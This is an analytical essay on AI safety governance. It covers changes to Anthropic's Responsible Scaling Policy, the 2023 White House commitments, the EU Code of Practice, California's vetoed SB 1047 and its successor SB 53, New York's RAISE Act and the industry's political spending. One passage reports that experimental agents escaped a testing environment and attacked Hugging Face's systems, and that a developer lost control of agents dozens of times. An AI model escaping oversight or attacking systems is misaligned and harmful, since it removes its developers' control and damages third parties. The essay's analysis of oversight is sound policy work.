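Companies can rewrite their frameworks at any time. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Several companies also judge acceptable risk by comparison with their competitors, so if one company loosens its standard, others can justify loosening theirs.

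Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frameworks, has the best-documented history. The company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached a dangerous level of ability. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its next level of safeguards, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and later that month it applied those safeguards for the first time. The timing suggests that Anthropic relaxed the requirement because it would soon have to meet it, although the company called the change minor.

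On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company now lists some stronger safeguards, such as protecting its weights from hostile states, as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. An executive gave TIME the same reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In place of the promise, the company agreed to publish safety goals and a regular report on its models' risks. It didn't lower any safeguard already in use.

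Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version had an exception for extreme emergencies, which Anthropic widened in 2024 to cover cases where a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would ever pause. They were unhappy at first with its retreat from the promise, but came to prefer an honest limit to a promise nobody would keep. Their main worry is that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

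Zvi Mowshowitz is much less forgiving in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them makes any later one harder to believe. The two sides disagree partly about what a promise is for. Correcting a promise is useful if it is a forecast of what the company will do, but a promise meant to bind the company when keeping it becomes burdensome is worth little if the company can withdraw it at that point.

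In April 2026 a former evaluator who had helped propose such policies concluded that companies' unilateral pledges seemed unlikely to hold. The evaluator wrote that most of the frameworks that followed Anthropic's were less strict, that many didn't mention withdrawing a model, and that xAI had plausibly already broken its own. This judgement deserves some weight because the evaluator was admitting that an idea they had supported had not worked.

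The policy probably changed Anthropic's conduct before 2026. Anthropic (2026) says it developed better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons to meet the policy's requirements. The company benefits from saying so, but in the same post it admits that its thresholds proved ambiguous and did little to create agreement about the risks. It also says it applied the stricter safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Without a written rule, a company under commercial pressure might well have waited for clearer evidence.

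Anthropic also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Both had other reasons to adopt one, since the British government had asked companies for their safety policies before the Bletchley summit and METR was promoting the same approach. But Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the policy probably influenced what the others wrote, even if some would have written a framework anyway.

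Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes how such influence could work through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but records from a competitor's hiring team would be better evidence than his account.

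Anthropic announced a training delay in November 2026, nine months after it dropped its promise to pause. No published rule therefore required the delay, and nobody knows whether the company would have kept the old promise if it had required a pause.

### From promises to law

The Biden administration presented the July commitments as "only a first step" towards binding rules. By September the White House was calling them a bridge to government action and said it was developing an executive order. The order, which Biden signed in October, made parts of three commitments mandatory by requiring developers of the largest models to tell the government their red-teaming results and how they protected their weights.

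The binding executive order that followed the commitments would most likely have come without them, since the same officials were working on both. The commitments may have made the order easier to issue, because a company that had just agreed to test its models could hardly object to reporting the results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left the voluntary commitments in place.

Frameworks have since become part of law. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice commits signatories that develop the most capable models to write a framework before they put a model on the market. The framework must define levels of risk by what a model can do, including at least one level that no current model has reached. Zhang and colleagues explain that signing the Code is voluntary but the duties behind it are binding. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way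 that it meets them. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require large developers to publish frameworks and follow them.

Lawmakers required a kind of document that companies had invented for themselves, with the same thresholds and planned safeguards. This is the best evidence that the promises influenced later laws. A company that had already published such a document could not easily call the idea impractical. The promises more likely affected what the laws contain than whether they exist. The EU had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, and without the companies' frameworks, its Code would probably have included some other form of risk assessment.

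Making frameworks legally enforceable may also make them vaguer. Stelling and colleagues report that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic now publishes a separate document to meet its legal duties and keeps its more ambitious goals elsewhere.

The opposite reading is that the promises delayed legislation. Within weeks of the White House commitments, Ee and O'Brien warned that they could become either a building block for regulation or "a blocker" to it. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules, in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies had promised to keep to them until regulation on the same issues came into force, and Tech Policy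 Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* cautioned that American legislation could take a long time. More than three years later, Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law on frontier models.

Congress might not have passed such a law anyway. Suppose there was a 10% chance that it would do so by the end of 2026 if companies had promised nothing. Even if the promises halved that chance, they lowered it by only five percentage points. The promises didn't stop the EU, California or New York from passing laws, so the better explanation there is that they made laws easier to pass. They probably made little difference in Congress either way.

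The postponement argument is stronger for the promise companies made to Trump. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a committee of the board. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023. This time the head of Microsoft and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended for their companies but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

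The accord goes further on outside checks than the 2023 commitments did, and its signatories accepted that its measures might eventually become law. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no legal requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Others wanted a law, but Trump had resisted new AI rules before anyone signed, so the accord probably gave him an alternative to point to without changing his mind.

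## California's SB 1047, its veto and the laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have turned several of the companies' promises into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. Because legislatures keep their drafts, the route from the first bill to the second is easier to follow than most of what happened at Bletchley or inside the companies. The drafts show that SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, but not whether California would have passed a similar law without it.

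### What SB 1047 required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on extra data) using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and more than $10 million, which few start-ups could have spent.

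The bill addressed "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or criminal acts by a model with little human supervision. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could have found elsewhere.

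SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol describing their tests and when they would order a shutdown. They would have had to publish the protocol, leaving out only sensitive parts, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. From 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Cloud companies would have had to check the identity of any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

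The bill also required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm, a standard similar to the one in ordinary negligence law. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first penalty could have reached $100 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to stop a violation before anyone was hurt.

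### Backers, opponents and amendments

Three campaign groups sponsored SB 1047: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the group behind the extinction statement. A June staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047* (2024), lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress among the trade associations opposing the bill. The state Senate had already passed it by 32 votes to 1.

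The committee's staff thought the bill was not onerous, partly because its risk assessments resembled those developers already claimed to carry out. If they were right, most of the bill's added effect would have come from the audits and the liability, and little from the assessments.

Legislators amended the bill at least five times between early June and late August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and most of the changes eased its requirements for developers. An early draft, reproduced on LegiPlex, let a developer claim an exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had hazardous capabilities. Legislators softened this to "reasonable assurance", then replaced the whole scheme with the duty of reasonable care.

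The June version also included a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would accredit auditors and charge fees. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final version dropped both the office and the certificate, but would have started annual audits two years earlier, in 2026. Legislators also removed rules on how developers priced access to their models and an explicit power for courts to order a model's deletion. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the final version.

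### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom warned in his veto message that regulating only the largest models could create a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or was used in high-risk settings, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

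Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as SB 1047 and so also leaves out smaller, specialised models. This suggests that leaving them out was not enough reason for a veto. He could reply that a badly chosen threshold does less damage in a law that mostly requires disclosure, but then his real objection to SB 1047 was the burden it put on developers above the threshold.

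Newsom's demand for evidence is more credible. He had experts study the question, and in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked other companies' systems, he ordered officials to work on some of the provisions he had vetoed. A governor waiting for evidence would have acted this way, but so would one waiting for public opinion to change, since the attacks also frightened voters.

Industry lobbying is a strong rival explanation for the veto. The Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for it and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). But the trade associations can't have had decisive influence over him, because he signed SB 53 despite opposition from the same Chamber and the Chamber of Progress. The large developers' positions match his decisions more closely. Meta and OpenAI fought SB 1047 and spoke politely of SB 53. Still, two decisions are weak evidence, and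 the burden that the companies disliked in SB 1047 may have bothered Newsom without their lobbying. Records of what he asked for in private that August would help to distinguish the two explanations.

In August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed". Newsom's veto message also describes the bill as well-intentioned, but politicians often say this about bills they reject, so the shared phrase is very weak evidence of influence. The members' separate influence is hard to detect because they raised many of the same objections as the companies, but they did make a veto easier to defend within his own party.

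The veto is no evidence that Newsom acted out of political ambition, because ambition would have explained signing the bill equally well. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) describes him as a likely presidential contender in 2028. A candidate might veto the bill to keep the technology industry friendly, or sign it to please the voters behind the "overwhelming public support" that one of the sponsors claimed in the title of its press release (Economic Security California Action, 2024).

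The best explanation for both decisions is that Newsom was unwilling to impose standards and liability that the state's largest AI developers opposed. The other reasons probably made the choice easier.

### From the veto to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he would convene experts to develop more workable protections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). He offered this group as his alternative to the bill, so the group very probably would not have existed in that form without the bill.

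The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group. Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both open letters, was among the reviewers of the draft.

That report's influence on SB 53 is less certain. The Los Angeles Times describes the group's work as the basis for the law. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), traces the law's approach to the report. Under that approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks their claims. Cuéllar co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent evidence of his group's influence. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also credited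 the group and said it had considered the lessons of California's earlier attempt, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

Wiener introduced SB 53 early in 2025, before the report, so the report can't have prompted the bill itself. The bill was then a narrower measure on whistleblowers and public computing, and he added the safety requirements in July, about three weeks after the report. The timing suggests that the report gave him the opportunity to widen the bill, and perhaps an argument that Newsom would find hard to reject.

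Much of what he added came from SB 1047. Earlier drafts of SB 53, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), required a "safety and security protocol", the term used in the vetoed bill, along with reports to the attorney general and, from 2030, independent audits. Legislators dropped the audits, renamed the protocol a "frontier AI framework" and directed incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Both bills describe CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, in almost identical words, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

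On the day of the veto, SB 1047's three sponsors promised to keep working on AI safety legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). Two of them, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored the new bill, SB 53, according to an official analysis (*SB 53*, California Legislature, 2025).

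The last step was Newsom's signing of SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, reports that legislators narrowed the bill and worked with the governor's office and major companies to address some of the industry's concerns. Newsom therefore signed a bill that his staff had helped shape. They had less reason to help shape SB 1047 once he had decided against it.

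### What SB 53 kept and dropped

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or $1 billion of damage |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care | Publish and follow it |
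| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Main penalties | 10% of training compute cost, 30% for repeats, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
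| Cloud customers | Identity checks | None |
| Whistleblowers | Protected, including contractors and advisers | Protected, but a narrower group |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

The largest loss between SB 1047 and SB 53 was a standard for how safe a model must be. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer's protocol careless even if the developer had followed it fully. Under SB 53, the state can punish a developer for breaking its own framework or lying about it, but a developer that promises little has few commitments it could violate. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the law a "weaker sequel".

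The penalties also fell sharply. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* reports that an earlier version of SB 53 set the fine for a first violation at $10 million. The final limit is $1 million, whereas SB 1047 could have cost the developer of a billion-dollar model $100 million. However, SB 1047's heaviest penalties would have applied only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53's also apply to paperwork violations.

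SB 53 also contains a duty that SB 1047 did not have in the same form. Large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). In July 2025, when the bill still required companies to publish such assessments, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that no major developer was doing so. This duty is the law's clearest addition to what developers were already doing, but the summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge their quality.

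### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Wiener had added safety plans to SB 53 and three months before California's legislature approved the amended bill. Even so, the RAISE Act is often described as a copy of SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* says New York replicated California's law, and KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that the RAISE Act's author, the assemblymember Alex Bores, built on SB 53.

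The New York bill looked more like SB 1047. It required a "safety and security protocol" and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", but it had no audit or shutdown requirements. So SB 1047 had already influenced a bill in another state before SB 53 took shape.

SB 53 influenced New York's RAISE Act after the legislature passed it but before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it. In October 2025 the bill was still awaiting her signature and carried fines of up to $30 million, as the law firm Mintz (2025) noted. Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that replaced much of the text with California's approach. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the largest fine to $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its financial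 regulator. Hochul's announcement presented the law as building on California's framework, which is much stronger evidence of SB 53's influence than a resemblance between the two laws would be. SB 53 therefore made New York's law weaker than the bill its legislature had passed. Hochul faced similar lobbying and might have weakened the bill anyway, but California gave her a ready-made text.

Illinois followed in 2026 with state representative Daniel Didech's SB 315, which KTVU describes as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Wiener had lost that requirement twice, first when SB 1047 was vetoed and again during the drafting of SB 53. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired both the New York and the Illinois laws. Similarities among the laws support this claim. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds provisions on transparency, safety frameworks and incident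 reporting in all three, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports the same pattern in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts. A drafter's note or an early version with California's wording would be better evidence that SB 53 inspired the Illinois law. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a federal bill that would override the state laws also treats them as a group.

### SB 53 since January 2026

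SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It probably led to few new safety frameworks, because most leading American developers had already published one. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that much of the law "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow". But a company that drops or ignores its framework now risks a fine. AEI, a free-market think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

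The first alleged breach came within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February. It was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cyber risk in its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

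Before 2026 this dispute would have been about OpenAI's reputation. Now it could cost OpenAI money, but only if the attorney general, whose office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, acts. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write the rules they must follow, since they can use vague wording as a defence.

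Much less is known about incident reports. In February the Office of Emergency Services was still working without its official reporting system and had posted contact details in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The public can't tell how many reports have been filed, if any, because the office's first annual summary isn't due until 2027 and individual reports are exempt from public-records requests.

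The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that SB 53's reporting rule misses serious events. Hundreds of experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days. Under the rule, a developer must report a loss of control only if it results in death or injury, though it must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. California's Attorney General says in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents. If the rule had worked as its supporters hoped, the state would probably have had those details already.

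That complaint is the state's most important enforcement action so far against a frontier developer, but its two claims rest on older laws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) identifies them as unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court has ruled on either claim. SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because the unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice. Even so, when California faced an actual loss of control, it didn't bring its main claims under SB 53, the law it had written for frontier AI. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and says it has strengthened its safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

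Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Both public cases fit that prediction, since a watchdog read OpenAI's documents in February and the victim discovered the July attack.

SB 1047 probably would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours of finding out, because the bill covered models acting on their own in ways that raised the risk of critical harm. But the bill's ban on using dangerous models exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and these agents were being tested. A shutdown switch would have helped only after somebody noticed a problem, and by the state's account OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The bill's best chance of preventing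 the attack was that an annual auditor would have spotted the weak monitoring. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article, questions whether the bill would have made AI much safer without strict enforcement and expert regulators. SB 1047 had perhaps a one in ten chance of stopping this attack, and a much better chance of alerting the state to earlier escapes.

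### The return of the vetoed provisions

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for independent AI auditors. They don't require any developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. Nine days later he ordered officials to recommend ways to require outside evaluators, a "kill switch" and reports of events like the Hugging Face attack, three requirements that SB 1047 had included in some form.

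The recommendations came out on 18 November, and some go further than the vetoed bill. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The recommendations, which are not yet law, would let the state order a shutdown in an emergency, set baseline safety standards, and limit the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

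Wiener, who has an obvious interest in thinking so, said he was glad that the framework he "laid out in 2024 is still being used to guide policy in 2026", according to a CalMatters article carried by Jefferson Public Radio. The attacks explain why Newsom acted that September. He could have got the ideas elsewhere, since emergency switches and outside inspectors are common in other industries and Dario Amodei had just called for third-party monitoring. SB 1047 may have reduced the drafting officials had to do. If the eventual bill reuses its definition of a "full shutdown", for instance, Wiener's claim will be much stronger.

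### Whether California needed SB 1047

SB 53 shares wording, an author and sponsors with SB 1047, so it is easy to argue that the earlier bill led to it, but harder to argue that California would have no such law without SB 1047.

Newsom was already interested in AI. In September 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047, he ordered state agencies to analyse the threats AI posed to critical infrastructure, and in the month before the veto he signed more than a dozen other AI bills. Developers had begun to publish safety frameworks, and by July 2025 these were also part of the EU's Code of Practice. A legislator looking for a moderate AI bill in 2025 could simply have made the frameworks compulsory.

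Comparing California with other states can't show what it would have done without SB 1047. New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts all considered similar laws, but their legislators could read SB 1047 and its successors, so those bills may have influenced them too.

Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had no veto to soften by appointing experts, and their report made it awkward for him to reject SB 53, which followed its approach. The large developers might also have fought SB 53, a disclosure law, harder if they had not just faced the stricter SB 1047, but nobody has shown that this comparison changed any company's position. Meta and OpenAI may have accepted SB 53 because it required little they weren't already doing.

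Suppose that at the start of 2024 the chance of California having a law like SB 53 by the end of 2025 was 50% with SB 1047 and 20% without it. Then there is about a 60% chance that the state had the law by then because of SB 1047. By the end of 2026 the gap would be much smaller, because the summer's attacks would have created pressure for a law even without SB 1047. If the figures for that date were 75% and 60%, the chance that California had the law because of SB 1047 would be 20%. These figures are guesses, but they make it more plausible that SB 1047 brought a disclosure law forward by a year or so than that the law would never have passed without it.

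### Whether a modest bill would have done as well

That calculation assumes that SB 1047 did not prevent an earlier law, but it may have. If Wiener had introduced something like SB 53 in 2024, the legislature would surely have passed it, since it passed a much tougher bill. Newsom might have signed it, since he wrote in his veto message that California must adopt safety protocols.

However, SB 53 had advantages in 2025 that a modest bill would have lacked a year earlier. Newsom's own experts had done preparatory work, and more developers had safety frameworks. In 2024, some companies objected to any state regulation of frontier models. The amendments to SB 1047 are weak evidence of whether Newsom would have signed a milder bill, because they kept its liability provisions and standard of care, and he never had to decide on a version without them. The chance that he would have signed a pure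 disclosure bill in 2024 seems close to even.

If Newsom had signed SB 1047, Californians would have had enforceable disclosure perhaps a year earlier. Judging by what SB 53 has achieved since January 2026, that would have been a small benefit. New York would probably still have ended up with a similar law, because Hochul cut the RAISE Act back to roughly California's level.

When the Hugging Face attack alarmed California's politicians, they already had SB 1047, a detailed text on shutdowns, audits and liability that both houses had passed. If the bill had been more modest, they would have had only a disclosure law to start from. This head start will have mattered only if the legislature now enacts some of SB 1047's provisions sooner, or in a stronger form, than it would have without that text.

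## Checking for unwanted effects

California probably passed its disclosure law sooner because of SB 1047, but the bill may also have provoked opponents who went on to block or weaken other laws. An assessor who looks only for the results organisers hoped for will miss any such damage, and so can never conclude that an intervention did more harm than good.

Leaving out harms also distorts comparisons between interventions. Suppose a high-profile campaign has a 30% chance of a gain worth 10 points and a 20% chance of damage worth 15. Its expected value is 3 − 3 = 0. A low-profile testing institute with a 20% chance of the same gain and no chance of damage has an expected value of 2. Someone who counts only gains would score the campaign at 3 and the institute at 2, and would fund the campaign even though the institute has the higher expected value.

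Claims of harm need the same tests as claims of success, because a lobbyist who fought a bill has as much reason to say it backfired as its sponsor has to say it worked. Critics mostly accuse the campaigners of 2023 to 2025 of provoking a backlash, distracting people from AI's present harms, helping AI companies, or speeding up the race to build more powerful systems.

### Leicht's case for a backlash

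Leicht made the backlash argument in December 2024, two months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Part of the argument is that advocates had to describe vivid dangers to win support for strict rules on systems that didn't exist yet, and politicians remembered the worst scenarios without the caveats. Leicht gives the example of AI-assisted pathogens. Some decision-makers became more alarmed than the evidence justified, and advocates who had stressed the danger lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk.

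Rules against future dangers also impose burdens immediately, while nobody's life gets noticeably better in the near term. And campaigners inherit their allies' opponents. In Europe, safety advocates who wanted the AI Act to cover general-purpose models ended up defending the whole Act. In California, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047, which let opponents portray the bill's supporters as people who simply wanted less AI. Many critics still opposed the bill after legislators made large concessions, which is partly why Leicht expected the opposition to last. Governments met much less resistance when they founded the testing institutes, so Leicht preferred institutions to early rules.

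Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* extended the argument after the Paris summit. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed expert briefings. By 2025 they had their own opinions, and their aides could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047. Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats, but Democrats did little to defend it. Leicht advised against another SB 1047-style fight in California and saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026 or 2028. These forecasts are useful because events could prove them wrong.

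### The fight over state laws

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Microsoft and Meta had made the moratorium a top priority, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

SB 1047 may have made some companies more eager for a moratorium, but they had many other reasons to want one. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to a trade association's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Only a small fraction were frontier safety bills, and a company facing the rest would have wanted relief anyway.

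Safety campaigners can't claim much credit for the moratorium's defeat either. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the Republicans who turned against it talked about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. The vote does show that Republicans were not united against AI regulation.

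Late that year, Congress again failed to pass a moratorium, and President Trump turned to an executive order. An early draft contains the best evidence for Leicht's argument, because it shows that somebody in the White House was angry with safety advocates. According to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, the drafters described SB 53 as "premised on the purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk, and blamed laws like California's and Colorado's on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy".

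Trump signed the final version, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025, without either passage. The only state law named in it is Colorado's, on algorithmic discrimination. Officials could still target SB 53, because Trump told them to look for laws that compel disclosure in ways that violate the First Amendment. But he dropped the attack on safety advocates and kept the draft's main measures, a task force to challenge state laws in court and a threat to withhold broadband money. The White House therefore probably would have wanted such an order even if nobody had campaigned about catastrophe.

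A year later, the federal government still had no statute overriding state AI laws. The clearest loss was Colorado's law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced it with a weaker one after Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled. California kept SB 53, New York and Illinois passed their own safety laws, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the trade association had asked him to veto. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Republican legislator in Utah withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports, though he plans to bring it back. If he withdrew it under pressure from Washington, that would be a real loss caused by the backlash.

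The next threat to the state laws is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. Leicht's forecast about Democrats now looks too pessimistic, although their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 votes most bills need.

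### The industry's political money

In August 2025, the industry's supporters launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with $100 million behind it. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, quotes the network's leaders saying they would be "the counterforce" to a "vast force" that wanted to slow down AI. This only weakly supports Leicht, because people raising money for a political fight will describe a powerful enemy whether or not that enemy prompted them to start.

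The rival explanation is that rich industries facing regulation now routinely build such committees. Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee, and shared a strategist with it. Crypto investors had faced no equivalent of the AI extinction letter when they built Fairshake. The dates also suggest that the Senate's rejection of the moratorium was a more immediate trigger than SB 1047, since the network appeared eight weeks after the Senate vote and eleven months after Newsom's veto. Meta and Google were funding committees of their own by 2026.

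If the chance of a large AI industry committee by the 2026 elections was 95% with the early push for binding rules and 85% without it, there is only about a one in ten chance that the committee existed because of the push. Both figures are guesses, but it is hard to justify putting the 85% much lower, given Fairshake.

The campaigners had more influence on whom the industry attacked. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. Public First, a rival network whose donors include Dario Amodei, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary by 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB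 1047, says Bores was polling in single digits before the industry's attacks made him famous. Calvin has an interest in saying so, but the industry's later conduct fits his account.

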